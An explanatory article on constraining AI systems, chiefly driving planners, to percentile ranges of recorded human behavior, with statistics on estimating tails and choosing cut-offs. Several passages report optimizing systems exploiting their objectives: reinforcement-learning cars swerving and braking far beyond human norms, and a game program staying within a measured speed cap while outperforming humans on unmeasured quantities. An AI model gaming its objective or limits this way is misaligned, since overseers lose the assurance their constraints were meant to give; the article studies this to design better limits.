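# Defining acceptable AI behavior by percentiles of observed human behavior

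## What it means to limit an AI to the normal human range

A percentile limit on an AI system is based on records of human behavior. Designers measure how people act, find the values that people rarely exceed, and then either forbid the system from exceeding them or penalize it when it does. Researchers have put limits of roughly this kind on driving software and game-playing programs. Hospitals and exchanges use related limits on drug doses and trades, and alignment theorists have proposed versions for systems that write text. The idea has no settled name, and work on it is scattered across these fields.

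Braking shows how such a limit works. When another car moves into the lane just ahead (a cut-in), the driver behind often has to slow down. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic. In the cut-in data, about one human deceleration in ten was harder than 1.96 m/s², and about one in a hundred was harder than 4.41 m/s², which slows a car by about 16 km/h every second. A percentile is the value below which a given percentage of observations falls, so 4.41 m/s² is the 99th percentile of human braking in these cut-ins. The rare, harder braking beyond it is the tail of the distribution.

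Suppose an engineer sets a cut-off of 4.41 m/s² for a planner, the software that chooses a self-driving car's path and speed, and deducts points in training whenever the planner brakes harder. The recorded drivers are the reference population, and deceleration is the measured quantity. If X is the measured quantity across the reference population, the cut-off is the number c for which P(X ≤ c) = 0.99. Many quantities need a lower cut-off as well as an upper one, since a car can follow too far behind as well as too close. The range between the two cut-offs, each set at a percentile of observed human behavior, is called a percentile envelope.

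Researchers can measure percentiles of human behavior without using them to limit an AI. Liu and colleagues used theirs to grade the difficulty of driving tests, counting a cut-in as high-risk if the car could avoid a crash only by braking harder than 99% of the human cases. *CaRL* (2025) does include a limit, with a similar value. It trains driving software by reinforcement learning, which rewards the results of the software's actions, and its reward includes a comfort threshold of 4.05 m/s² for braking. That figure comes from bounds that other researchers fitted to human driving, with no stated percentile.

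The deduction of points makes this a soft limit, which the planner can exceed by accepting a lower reward. If b is the braking and c the cut-off, a simple version subtracts λ · max(0, b − c) from the reward, where λ is the penalty for each unit of excess. A hard limit removes every action with b > c from the planner's options. From 50 km/h, a car needs about 22 metres to stop at 4.41 m/s² and about 14 metres at 7.06 m/s², which Liu and colleagues take as the physical limit on a dry road. With the cut-off at 4.41 m/s², only a soft limit lets the planner stop those eight metres shorter when it needs to.

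Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, see the same fact as a weakness of soft limits. A policy is the rule a system uses to pick an action in each situation. Under a soft limit, the best policy will still break the limit whenever the benefit of the evasive maneuver outweighs the penalty. They argue that penalties can therefore shape a driving style but cannot reliably mark some actions as unacceptable.

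### The four choices

Anyone who builds a percentile envelope has to decide whose behavior to record, which quantity to measure, which percentile to use as the cutoff, and what should happen when behavior falls outside it. Each decision can change the limit substantially.

A limit based on a percentile of human driving depends on who was driving, where, and which moments are counted. In *Highway traffic data* (2019), an analysis of recordings from German highways, only 0.9% of vehicles braked harder than 1.5 m/s². The 99th percentile there is therefore close to 1.5, about a third of the cut-in figure. Part of the difference arises because the highway analysis counts all vehicles, most of which had no reason to brake, while the cut-in data cover only moments that call for a response. Beale and Ali (2025), in *Summarizing Normative Driving Behavior From Large-Scale NDS Datasets for Vehicle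 System Development*, compared headways, the time gap to the car in front, on American roads with a 65 mph limit. Drivers aged 16 to 19 covered about 25% of their miles at a headway under one second, compared with about 11% for drivers aged 65 to 69. A minimum headway based on these records would depend on which age group supplied them.

Choosing which quantity to limit was a problem for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. *Towards Human-Like RL* (Ho, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) reports that without a limit its speed peaked at 900 and sometimes 1,500 actions per minute, against at most 600 for people. DeepMind (2019) tightened the limits for a later version with the help of a professional player, Dario Wünsch. Oriol Vinyals, a research scientist, said in Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* that the program could now take no more than 22 actions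 in any five seconds and never spiked to a rate "statistically too high compared to good players". This limit was based on the play of good players, though nobody published a percentile for it. It is harder to judge whether the limit made the contest even. People waste many of their actions on repeated clicks, and AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* lists other things that a raw count leaves out, including mouse accuracy and the difference between combat and routine actions. A program can therefore stay within the human range on the measured quantity while far exceeding it on another that matters more for winning.

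The percentile used as the limit varies widely. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (Huang, Zhang and Peng, 2018) takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each driver's acceleration as that driver's limits and averages them across drivers, which puts the braking limit at 2.81 m/s² on highways and 2.64 m/s² on local roads. *A Decision-Making Strategy for Car Following Based on Naturalist Driving Data* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) fits a curve three standard deviations from the human average, which in a normal distribution leaves about 0.3% of observations outside. Rothenhäusler and colleagues place their looser limits at "observed human driving extremes" and give no percentile. Traffic engineers have long consulted the 85th percentile when setting speed limits, a threshold that excludes far more ordinary driving than any of these.

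Behavior beyond the cut-off can also be treated in more ways than with a hard or soft limit. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) says that the comfort score in nuPlan, a standard test on which developers compare driving planners, drops to zero once the car breaks a single bound. A planner that slightly exceeds the braking bound therefore loses as much of its comfort score as one that slams to a halt. If the penalty grew with the excess, the slight breach would barely lower the score.

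### Why anyone would want such a limit

Human preferences are often hard to write down, even when they are easy to apply to a case. Most people can tell when a driver brakes too hard, but few could say what rate of deceleration is too much. Records of behavior offer a way around this problem. *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) argues that a designer may have no explicit rules, only examples of a doctor's decisions or of films that a parent does and doesn't allow. The system it describes learns constraints from a teacher's verdicts on such examples, and a parameter from 0 to 1 sets how far the system follows reward instead of those constraints. A percentile envelope needs only a record of what people did, with no verdicts, so it is easier to build but cruder.

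Large sets of such records exist. The driving study behind Beale and Ali's headways covers 5.4 million trips and more than 34 million miles by over 3,400 drivers, with the driving data divided into intervals of a tenth of a second. Researchers can use these data to measure the distances drivers kept without asking them what they considered safe.

Ordinary human behavior also has a known safety record. Liu and colleagues put the crash rate of human drivers in Michigan at 3.00 per million miles, or one crash in about 330,000 miles. That rate is only partial evidence of how safe a car would be if it stayed within the range of human driving. The rate reflects all of the drivers' habits together, including their sense of when to brake, and a cap on braking force reproduces just one of those habits.

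Other road users matter as well. Beale and Ali want automated vehicles to be reasonably predictable to passengers and surrounding traffic. Huang and colleagues want them to fit the local driving culture, and suspect that other vehicles ran into Waymo's test cars in California 13 times in 2015 and 2016 partly because the test cars drove unusually. They offer this as a hypothesis, and 13 collisions are too few to support much more.

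The reason closest to AI research is that optimization without limits can produce behavior outside the human range. Rothenhäusler and colleagues trained simulated cars by reinforcement learning with no limit on comfort. The cars learned to avoid collisions by braking sharply and steering hard at the last second, and on more than a quarter of their steps they were outside the range of even aggressive human driving. Their jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, peaked at about 46 times the limit. No one had thought to forbid this behavior because no human driver does it. A limit taken from human records rules out such behavior even if no one foresaw it, provided that it shows up in a measured quantity.

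### Imitation, written rules and limits on results

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce recorded human actions, including the rare ones, in the proportions in which they occur. A perfect imitator of the drivers in the cut-in data would brake harder than 4.41 m/s² about once in a hundred cut-ins, as they did. An envelope with a hard limit removes that tail but does not constrain behavior within the limit. Once the envelope was in force, the simulated cars of Rothenhäusler and colleagues spent about 74% of their steps in the band of acceleration between normal and aggressive driving, at the edge of what the limit allowed. A human driver might take any one of these actions, but a driver who took them all would not seem normal.

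Limiting an AI to the human range ties it less closely to human behavior than imitation does, which is also its appeal. Ho and colleagues point out that human demonstrations cap an imitator's performance, and Li and colleagues object that imitation only simulates human driving without improving its safety, efficiency or comfort. The system Li and colleagues built uses human data to bound the actions and reinforcement learning to choose among them. A quantilizer, which draws at random from the most useful fraction of the actions people might take, lies between imitation and this approach.

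Written rules can contradict the human range. On the highways that Huang and colleagues studied, cars in free-flowing traffic went significantly faster than the posted limit, and the excess was largest where the limit was low. In Beale and Ali's data, drivers aged 16 to 19 covered more than three quarters of their miles on 65 mph roads at up to 15 mph over the limit. A range computed from those drivers would accept speeding as normal. A car that obeyed the limit would stand out, which Huang and colleagues call a dilemma for robot drivers. Designers can also limit strange behavior without computing any percentile. Ho and colleagues penalized game-playing agents for shaking and spinning, which human players rarely do, and set the penalties themselves.

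Some uses of human data impose no limit on an AI. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) measured how human attitudes to risk vary across three kinds of task to show where language models fall within that spread. It did not treat the human answers as a standard of correctness.

A limit on results applies to the outcomes of a system's actions, however it acts. For example, it might require a self-driving car to crash less often than people do. Outcomes are closer to what most of us care about, but they take longer to check. A cap on braking can be checked ten times a second, while crashes are so rare that, by estimates Liu and colleagues cite, a car might need hundreds of millions of test miles to show that it matches human drivers.

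The two kinds of limit can also disagree, because a result depends on the situation as well as the action. A cut-off on braking force treats braking at 6 m/s² for a child in the road the same as braking that hard on an empty road, though only the first is right. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and found it overly cautious in most of the tests it passed. In 79% of the cut-in cases, it fell into their most conservative category before the other car had finished moving over. Yet its estimated crash rate was about 1,000 times that of an average human driver. Its caution in one situation did not prevent crashes in others. When an oncoming car drifted into its lane, for example, it crashed in 71% of cases.

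*Comfort by Construction* shows a disagreement in the other direction. Enforcing the human envelope nearly eliminated violations but raised the share of simulated cars that collided from 0.48% to 1.65%. Rothenhäusler and colleagues consider the lower figure artificially low because it depends on maneuvers that no occupant of a real car would accept. They are right about the wildest swerves, but their envelope is well within a car's physical limits, so it also excludes some maneuvers that a passenger would gladly accept to avoid a crash. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning* (2026) reports a similar conflict on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of difficult traffic scenes. Across twenty driving methods, those with better comfort scores tended to drive worse (correlation −0.73). The comfort bounds came from ordinary human driving, but the scenes often called for a hard brake or a sharp swerve.

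Three objections apply to percentile envelopes in any field. If most people make the same mistake, it falls inside the envelope, so the limit allows it. If a system finds a better way of acting than anything people do, the limit may forbid it for being unusual. And a cut-off computed from one group of people, in one place and period, may be wrong for another.

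## Estimating the limits from records of human behavior

Most of the work of setting a percentile limit is turning recordings into a list of comparable numbers. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) describes the steps for driving. A 2021 United Nations regulation requires that automated lane-keeping systems cause no "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions. To quantify "foreseeable", de Gelder and Op den Camp measured what the surrounding traffic does. A designer who wants to limit the automated car itself can apply the same steps to human drivers' own actions.

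Twenty experienced drivers each covered a 50 km route six times in a car with three radars and a camera, which gave 63 hours of data. To find comparable situations, the researchers used software to tag each nearby vehicle with labels such as "leading vehicle" or "decelerating", then searched for combinations of tags. They found 1,300 episodes in which the car ahead slowed down, 297 cut-ins and 291 approaches to a slower vehicle. For each episode they computed quantities such as the average deceleration of the car ahead as it slowed down. Peak deceleration would have given higher numbers, so a limit based on these averages is not comparable to a car's braking at a single moment.

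The remaining steps are to sort the values and read off the percentile. The 99th percentile of n sorted observations is at about rank 0.99n. For the 1,300 episodes of slowing down, that is the 1,287th value, with 13 episodes above it. Only one episode would be above the 99.9th percentile.

Another 63 hours on the same route would produce a different 1,287th value, so the cut-off needs a margin of error. In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks showed how to attach one without knowing the shape of the distribution. His tolerance limit is a value that, with a chosen confidence, lies above at least a chosen share p of the population. If the observations are independent, the number that fall below the true percentile follows a binomial distribution. In the notation of *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026), the limit for 95% confidence is the kth smallest observation, where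 k is the smallest whole number such that

Σ C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n−j) ≥ 0.95, summed from j = 0 to k − 1.

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j observations out of n. In the 11,701 recorded cut-ins, the 99th percentile is roughly the 117th-hardest braking. A designer who wants 95% confidence that the limit reaches the true percentile has to set it at about the 100th-hardest. A designer more worried about permitting too much should set it at about the 136th-hardest, which gives 95% confidence that the limit is below the true percentile. Both shifts are small because there are so many observations.

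### How many observations a tail needs

In a small sample, even the largest observation may not give an upper bound on a high percentile with the required confidence. Each independent observation falls below the true 99th percentile with probability 0.99, so all n fall below it with probability 0.99^n. The largest observation therefore exceeds the 99th percentile with probability 1 − 0.99^n, which first reaches 95% at n = 299. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) also lists 299 observations for 95% confidence, and 459 for 99%. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 95% confidence requires 2,995 observations, and each further nine in the percentile multiplies the requirement by about ten.

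These are minimum figures, and a cut-off based on them is crude. The largest of 299 observations lies on average at about the 99.7th percentile, so it is usually a looser limit than the designer intended. With 473 observations, the designer can use the second-largest as the limit instead. That many observations are also enough for the range from the smallest to the largest to cover 99% of the population.

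The largest observation also varies a lot from sample to sample. Nuclear engineers often use the 95th percentile with 95% confidence, for which 59 runs of a reactor simulation are enough. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) reports a test of this rule that compared one sample of 59 values with 1,000 further samples of the same size from the same distribution. In 234 of them, the largest value exceeded the first sample's maximum. Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, call this a "remarkable weakness" of the method. Two teams that sampled the same drivers equally often could therefore set noticeably different limits, and a planner could satisfy one team's limits while violating the other's.

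All of these calculations assume independent observations, but recordings of behavior contain far fewer independent observations than their size suggests. In *Statistical Characteristics of Driver Acceleration Behavior and Its Probability Model*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2019) analyzed more than 123 million readings from 32 drivers, who covered 121,951 km around Shanghai. The sensors took ten readings a second, so two seconds of hard braking produced twenty nearly identical readings. If braking habits differ mainly from person to person, the relevant sample size is closer to 32 than to 123 million, and a group of 32 has a little over a one in four chance of including even one of the hardest-braking 1% of drivers.

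Researchers have also tested directly for when they have enough data. *How Much Data is Enough?* (2017) proposes a statistical test and tries it on car-following. Liu, Zhao and colleagues adapted the test, adding 100,000 readings at a time and checking how much the estimated distribution changed. The distributions for braking and acceleration settled after about 2.3 million readings, while the one for speed took about 90 million. This is useful for modeling typical driving but is weak evidence about a tail, because the test weights each part of the distribution by how often it occurs. The top thousandth could still be shifting after the overall measure has settled.

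A large sample can still be biased. In *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias*, McVittie, Lysy and Asgharian (2026) studied surveys of dementia patients, which include too many people who live long with the disease because they are more likely to be alive when the survey is taken. In simulations, the usual formula for tolerance limits gave too small a sample size in almost all of the biased cases. Their correction works well but requires knowing the form of the bias. Roadside recordings have a similar bias, since a camera at a junction films daily commuters far more often than occasional visitors, and designers may not know the form it takes.

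Data processing can also remove the tail. In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a widely used collection of 20-second traffic clips, software estimated each vehicle's position at each moment using frames from before and after it. This smoothing removes sensor noise but can also flatten sudden braking. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared the dataset with their own helicopter footage of robotaxis in Phoenix and found that it contained too few short headways and abrupt decelerations. Smoothing may explain only part of the gap, because the two sets of recordings differ in year and place. The comparison covered automated vehicles, but the same software also tracked the human drivers in the dataset, so a limit computed from their smoothed tracks would probably be too strict.

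Even cleaning the data requires deciding which extreme values to keep. Zhang and colleagues discarded lane changes with accelerations above 10 m/s², which are almost certainly tracking errors. A stricter filter of, say, 5 m/s² would also have deleted real emergency stops.

### Extrapolating beyond the records

When a designer wants a percentile that the data barely reach, the only option left is to extend the curve. Extreme value theory gives a reason to prefer one kind of curve over others. For a broad class of distributions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution,

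G(z) = 1 − (1 + γz/β)^(−1/γ),

where z is the excess, β sets its scale and γ sets how slowly the tail thins out. When γ is positive the tail is heavy, meaning that extreme values are more common than an exponential curve would predict. When γ is negative there is a largest possible value.

In de Gelder and Op den Camp's data, the hardest tenth of the slowing-down episodes had average decelerations above 1.18 m/s². They fitted the curve to those episodes alone and got γ = 0.051 and β = 0.36 m/s². They also defined the cut-off by a rate instead of a percentile. A car met 20.6 slowing-down episodes an hour, so allowing one episode beyond the cut-off every ten hours put the cut-off at the 99.5th percentile, or 2.34 m/s². Allowing one every hundred hours raised it to 3.36 m/s².

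A second method, kernel density estimation, gave limits of 3.01 and 5.41 m/s² from the same 63 hours of data. It places a small bell curve on every observation and adds the curves up. The results of the two methods are not directly comparable, because the second covered the car's initial speed and the size of its slowdown as well as its deceleration. But part of the difference may come from the bell curves, because the estimate beyond the most extreme observation depends heavily on their shape, which the researchers chose to simplify the calculation. They recommend roughly as many hours of data as the average time between exceedances, so the hundred-hour limit needed about 100 hours and they had 63. Extreme value theory gives a better-founded curve, but it still needs enough data.

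The choice of curve matters more at higher percentile cut-offs. Liu, Zhao and colleagues found that a Pareto distribution fitted their drivers' braking best. With their fitted parameters, the 99th percentile is about 2.6 m/s², the 99.9th about 4.3 and the 99.99th about 6.5. An exponential curve with the same mean gives 2.3, 3.4 and 4.6. An engineer could use either curve to set a limit at the 99th percentile, but at the 99.99th, the exponential limit would exclude braking between 4.6 and 6.5 m/s² that is within the human range under the Pareto curve.

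For the most extreme percentiles, limits may have to be estimated from evidence other than driving records. Liu and colleagues built a traffic simulation that reproduces recorded driving, but crashes are too rare in such records for the simulation to produce them at the right rate. They therefore made simulated drivers occasionally overlook a neighboring car and used crash statistics to tune how often they did so.

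### What other road users may do: IEEE 2846 and the UniD study

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the assumptions that an automated vehicle's safety model must make about other road users, expressed as bounds on their speed, acceleration and other motion. These bounds don't limit what the car itself may do, but estimating them from data poses the same problem as estimating limits for the car. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) shows how a shortage of data affects the estimates.

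They used UniD, a set of almost three hours of drone recordings from one site on the university campus in Aachen, Germany. The recordings include 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. A script treated each car in turn as the automated one, found the situations it was in, and stored the movements of everyone around it. They set the bound for each quantity at the largest value in the sample. The table gives their results for a road user who brakes ahead of the car. The last column is calculated from the number of cases using Wilks's formula, on the assumption that the cases are independent.

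| Road user ahead | Cases | Hardest braking (m/s²) | Chance that it exceeds the true 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 328 | 2.01 | 96% |
| Cyclist | 132 | 2.46 | 73% |
| Motorcyclist | 17 | 1.94 | 16% |
| Pedestrian | 3 | 0.95 | 3% |

Certad and colleagues acknowledge that the pedestrian figure may be unrepresentative. The motorcyclist figure is hardly more representative. Even the 96% for vehicles is optimistic, because the same vehicle can appear in several cases and all the cases come from one site.

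A sample maximum also depends on a single observation. The highest speed recorded for pedestrians crossing the road was 8.24 m/s, or about 30 km/h, and the highest acceleration was 6.45 m/s². These values could come from a sprinting student or a tracking error, and we can't tell which from the maximum alone. A high percentile would be less sensitive to one bad reading, but most of these groups have too few cases to estimate one.

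Underestimating the tail makes the car brake too gently if the estimate limits its own braking, but makes it not cautious enough if the estimate is used to predict how hard others brake. At 50 km/h, a vehicle braking at the Aachen bound of 2.01 m/s² needs about 48 metres to stop, but at 4.41 m/s², the 99th percentile in the cut-in data, it needs about 22. A car that relied on the Aachen bound would therefore overestimate the stopping distance of the vehicle ahead by about 26 metres if that vehicle braked at the higher rate.

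### Conditioning on context

A single percentile for all driving combines situations that have little in common. A braking limit of 1.5 m/s², taken from all traffic on the German highways, would be too strict when another car cuts in and too loose on an empty road, where it would allow a car to brake at 1.4 m/s² for no reason.

The obvious remedy is to compute a separate percentile for each kind of situation. Speed is the easiest condition to use, because every recording includes it. In the Shanghai data, drivers braked, accelerated and cornered hardest at 18 to 36 km/h and more gently at lower and higher speeds. Liu, Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that people drive slowly in complicated traffic, where they have to react more often, while at higher speeds the road is simpler and they slow down in advance. If that is right, a limit based on speed alone would work badly in a highway emergency.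 The limit would be strict because most drivers at that speed had no need to brake hard, but the car would need to.

A better condition would be the minimum braking that the situation requires, which Liu and colleagues already calculate to grade their tests. A designer could compare each driver's braking with that minimum and limit the excess. Braking at 6 m/s² would then be acceptable if the gap required 5.5 m/s², but not if it required only 1 m/s².

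Dividing the data into finer groups leaves fewer observations in each. If a designer divided the 11,701 cut-ins by four speed ranges, three gap sizes, wet or dry road, and day or night, the 48 groups would average 244 cut-ins each, fewer than the 299 that Wilks's formula requires. The groups that matter most, such as short gaps at high speed on a wet road at night, would have the fewest.

Quantile regression avoids dividing the data into separate groups by fitting the percentile as a smooth function of speed, gap and other conditions. To estimate the 99th percentile, it penalizes each observation above the curve 99 times as heavily, per unit of distance, as one below it. The best-fitting curve then leaves about 1% of the observations above it. Because the curve is smooth, data from similar conditions can inform the estimate where observations are sparse, but where there are almost no data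 the curve is again an extrapolation.

Conditioning also creates a practical risk, because the car has to recognize which situation it is in. If its software mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, the emergency limit applies and the car may brake hard unnecessarily.

### Many measures at once

Designers usually limit more than one quantity. If they limit twenty independent measures, each at its 1st and 99th percentiles, a normal human episode stays within any one pair of limits with probability 0.98, and within all twenty pairs with probability 0.98^20, or about 0.67. About a third of ordinary human episodes therefore violate at least one limit. Real measures are often correlated, since a driver who brakes hard usually also produces high jerk, so the true share could be from 2%, if the same episodes break every limit, to 40%, if no episode breaks more than one. The problem is worst where a single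 violation counts as failure, as it does for the comfort bounds in nuPlan.

For twenty independent limits to pass 99% of human episodes together, each has to be set at about the 0.025th and 99.975th percentiles. By Wilks's formula, each cut-off then requires about 12,000 observations instead of 299. The confidence levels also need adjusting, because a designer who is 95% confident in each of two independent limits can be only about 90% confident that both are right. Pál and Makai point out that Wilks's formula takes a different form when engineers limit two or more quantities.

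Setting a separate limit for each variable also permits combinations that people avoid, and widening the limits does not solve this problem. Suppose a car may brake at up to 5 m/s² and corner at up to 5 m/s². Doing both at once produces a total acceleration of 7.07 m/s², which is about the physical limit on a dry road. In the Shanghai data, drivers braked hard and cornered hard but seldom did both at once. On a plot of these accelerations, the region they used therefore had four inward-curving or nearly straight sides, which met at points along the braking, accelerating and cornering axes.

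Alternatively, the designer can estimate the joint density of all the quantities and draw the boundary where it becomes low. The designer finds a threshold t such that 99% of human observations have a density of at least t, and treats anything with a lower density as outside the envelope. In the Shanghai data, the contour at one thousandth of the peak density enclosed 98.96% of the readings. This boundary reflects how the quantities vary together in human behavior, but estimating it takes more data. The estimated joint distribution of forward and sideways acceleration needed about 7.4 million readings to stabilize, compared with 2.3 million for forward acceleration alone, and every added quantity makes the observations sparser.

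A joint density and a conditional percentile can also set different limits from the same records. The Shanghai drivers were more likely to be cornering hard when they braked harder, so a cornering limit conditioned on hard braking would be looser than one computed from all driving. But the combination of hard braking and hard cornering was very rare overall, so a joint-density boundary would be tight there. A designer has to decide whether to exclude behavior that is rare across all driving or behavior that is unusual for a driver who is already braking hard.

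Human behavior may also have gaps in the middle. In *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, a dissertation on video games, Lin (2025) describes it as "not a unified or convex set". Drivers facing an obstacle, for example, may steer around it to the left or to the right. A percentile range for steering would contain both choices and the path straight into the obstacle. A joint density can exclude that path if the quantities include the obstacle's position.

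### Learning the boundary from behavior

Machine learning can estimate a boundary when nobody can list the right quantities in advance. For example, conservative Q-learning, a method of reinforcement learning from recorded data, lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the records. Lin notes that this creates a soft boundary around recorded behavior without anyone specifying a cut-off.

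Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer the limits that people were observing. The designer supplies recordings of human behavior and a reward, such as points for reaching a destination quickly. A policy trained on that reward alone will often do things that people avoid, like cutting across a sidewalk. Nobody takes this shortcut even though it earns more reward, which suggests that it is forbidden. The algorithm learns a function ζ(s, a), between 0 and 1, that estimates how acceptable action a is in situation s. It then retrains the policy to avoid actions with low values, compares the result with the recordings, and repeats these steps until the remaining differences are small.

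A common version models the probability of a whole human trajectory τ as proportional to exp(r(τ)) · ζ(τ), where r(τ) is the trajectory's total reward and ζ(τ) is the product of the acceptability values along it. Fitting this model to the recordings raises ζ where people go more often than the current policy and lowers it where the policy goes more often than people. Unlike the system of Balakrishnan and colleagues, which learned from a teacher's verdicts, this method does not have to be given examples of unacceptable behavior, because the policy generates them during training.

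One advantage over percentiles is that the algorithm does not forbid an action just because it is rare. Few people take pointless detours, but the assumed reward already accounts for this, so the algorithm does not need to learn a prohibition. The weakness is that the learned limits depend on that reward. If it omits passengers' comfort, the algorithm may mistake drivers' preference for gentle braking for a hard limit. A learned limit also has no percentile, so to find out how strict it is, a designer has to test it on human recordings not used in training and count how many it rejects. If those recordings contain few emergencies, the count will be of little use in judging whether the limit permits an emergency stop.

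## Choosing the percentile and the penalty

Records of behavior show how rare an action is, but not how rare it has to be before a system should avoid it. A designer could use the 11,701 recorded cut-ins to set a braking limit at the 95th, 99th or 99.9th percentile, and the data give no reason to choose one over another. Rarity is also a poor guide to harm, since very hard braking is rare and often prevents a crash, while following too closely is common and dangerous. The designer therefore has to base the cut-off on a judgment made outside the data.

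Many analysts use a conventional threshold, such as the 95th or 99th percentile, or three standard deviations from the mean, which the engineer Walter Shewhart proposed for quality control. Hofmeister, Law and colleagues (2025), in *A method to identify prescription drug targets for health technology reassessment*, applied Shewhart's rule to 8,136 prescribers in Alberta, Canada. They flagged a prescriber if the share of their patients receiving a class of drug differed from the provincial average θ by more than 3 · √(θ(1 − θ)/n), where n is the prescriber's number of patients. If the average is 20%, the limits are about 8% and 32% for a prescriber with 100 patients, and 16% and 24% for one with 1,000. These limits show how far chance alone could plausibly move a prescriber from the average. They are not percentiles of prescribers, and for statins many general practitioners fell outside them.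 This mattered little because the flags were used only to choose drugs for review.

The share of behavior excluded by a limit at three standard deviations depends on the shape of the distribution. The upper limit excludes 0.13% of observations in a normal distribution, 1.8% in an exponential one, and at most 10% in any distribution. The main advantage of a conventional cut-off is that designers who adopt it in advance cannot move it later to suit the system under test.

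Another approach sets the cut-off by how often the designer will tolerate its being exceeded. If a situation arises r times an hour and the designer tolerates ε exceedances an hour, the cut-off belongs at the percentile 1 − ε/r. De Gelder and Op den Camp used a rate of one exceedance every ten hours, which put the cut-off at the 99.5th percentile for a car ahead slowing down and at the 97.9th for cut-ins, which happened less often, 4.7 times an hour. A rate is easier to discuss than a percentile because it describes what a passenger would experience. De Gelder and Op den Camp leave the right rate to future work, but they suggest that large-scale deployment may need a much lower one than those they tried. At one exceedance per hundred hours, a fleet driving 10,000 hours a day would encounter a hundred exceedances daily.

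The choice of rate can change the cut-off considerably. For cut-ins, de Gelder and Op den Camp estimated a lower bound on the speed of the car cutting in, relative to the car behind it. When they lowered the tolerated rate from one in ten hours to one in a hundred, the bound fell from 81% of the following car's speed to 42%.

If people review every flag, the cut-off may depend on how many flags they can handle. A team that can check 500 of a million actions a day needs a cut-off at the 99.95th percentile. This ties the limit to staffing instead of danger, but with good reason, since people who receive too many false alarms stop paying attention, as nurses' frequent overrides of infusion-pump alerts suggest.

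Experts can also start from a percentile and adjust it. USLIMITS2, a US government web tool for setting speed limits, applies decision rules written by expert panels. According to NCHRP's *Development of a Posted Speed Limit Setting Procedure and Tool*, a report from a US highway research program, the tool recommends a limit close to the median speed, instead of the 85th percentile, on streets with many pedestrians, cyclists, parked cars or driveways. Such rules can account for dangers that the speed data omit, but their quality depends on the experts' judgment. They also help only if people use them, and in a survey of 740 practitioners, 84% had never used the tool.

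The most direct method weighs the harm a limit prevents against the benefit it gives up. Let p be the probability that an action causes harm, H the size of that harm, and B the benefit lost if the system is barred from the action. The limit should exclude the action when p · H > B, so the best cut-off is where p · H = B. For speed limits, this would mean minimizing the total cost of travel time, running vehicles, crashes, noise and pollution. NCHRP reports that no road authority has adopted this method, which requires numbers that are hard to get.

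### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a system takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a cut-off at the 99th percentile flags 10,000 actions, including 90 of the harmful ones. The cut-off catches 90% of the harmful actions and flags only about 1% of the harmless ones, but 9,910 of the 10,000 flags are false. This is because harmful actions are so rare that even 1% of the harmless ones outnumber them by about a hundred to one.

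Raising the cut-off makes a larger share of the flags correct, but the system misses more harmful actions. At the 99.9th percentile, it would flag 1,000 actions. If 50 of those were harmful, 5% of the flags would be correct, and the system would miss 50 harmful actions instead of 10.

The flags at the 99th percentile are still informative, since a flagged action is about 900 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one. Whether that is enough depends on what happens after a flag. Blocking all 10,000 flagged actions would prevent 90 harmful ones but also block 9,910 harmless ones, or about 110 for each harm prevented. This is worthwhile if the harm is more than 110 times as bad as blocking a harmless action. A fatal overdose is easily that much worse than a minute's delay for a second check, but an awkward sentence in an email is not.

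To choose a cut-off on these grounds, a designer has to know how the probability of harm changes with the measured quantity. This requires records that link each action and its situation to the outcome. A rate estimated from k events has a relative error of roughly 1/√k, so estimating the rate of harm to within about 10% requires 100 harmful events. If one action in 1,000 near the cut-off is harmful, the designer needs 100,000 actions from near the cut-off. If only 1% of all actions are that close to it, the full dataset has to contain 10 million actions.

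The designer also has to know what would have happened if the driver had acted differently. Drivers who brake very hard probably crash more often in the next few seconds than drivers who brake gently, because they were already in danger. A simple comparison would make hard braking look like a cause of crashes. The designer needs to compare hard and gentle braking in the same emergency, which requires closely matched cases or a good simulation. Once a hard limit is in force, this problem gets worse, because the system no longer takes the actions whose outcomes the designer wants to learn about.

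### The 85th percentile speed rule

Traffic engineers have faced these problems for more than eighty years. American authorities commonly base speed limits on the speed that 85% of freely moving vehicles do not exceed. The rule governs people rather than machines, but it is probably the longest-running public example of using a percentile of human behavior as a standard.

Grembek, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Research Synthesis for AB 2363 Zero Traffic Fatalities Task Force*, trace the rule to the late 1930s, when engineers were struggling to calculate safe speeds from the many factors that affect them. In 1937 a committee of the National Safety Council, a US nonprofit, argued that most drivers must be choosing safe speeds most of the time, since they had only one injury accident per 250,000 miles. For roads with little or no history of collisions, the committee suggested using the speed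 that 80% or 90% of vehicles did not exceed. A 1938 pamphlet for police used 85%, assuming that this share of drivers was "sufficiently careful", but described a later check against accident records as "absolutely necessary".

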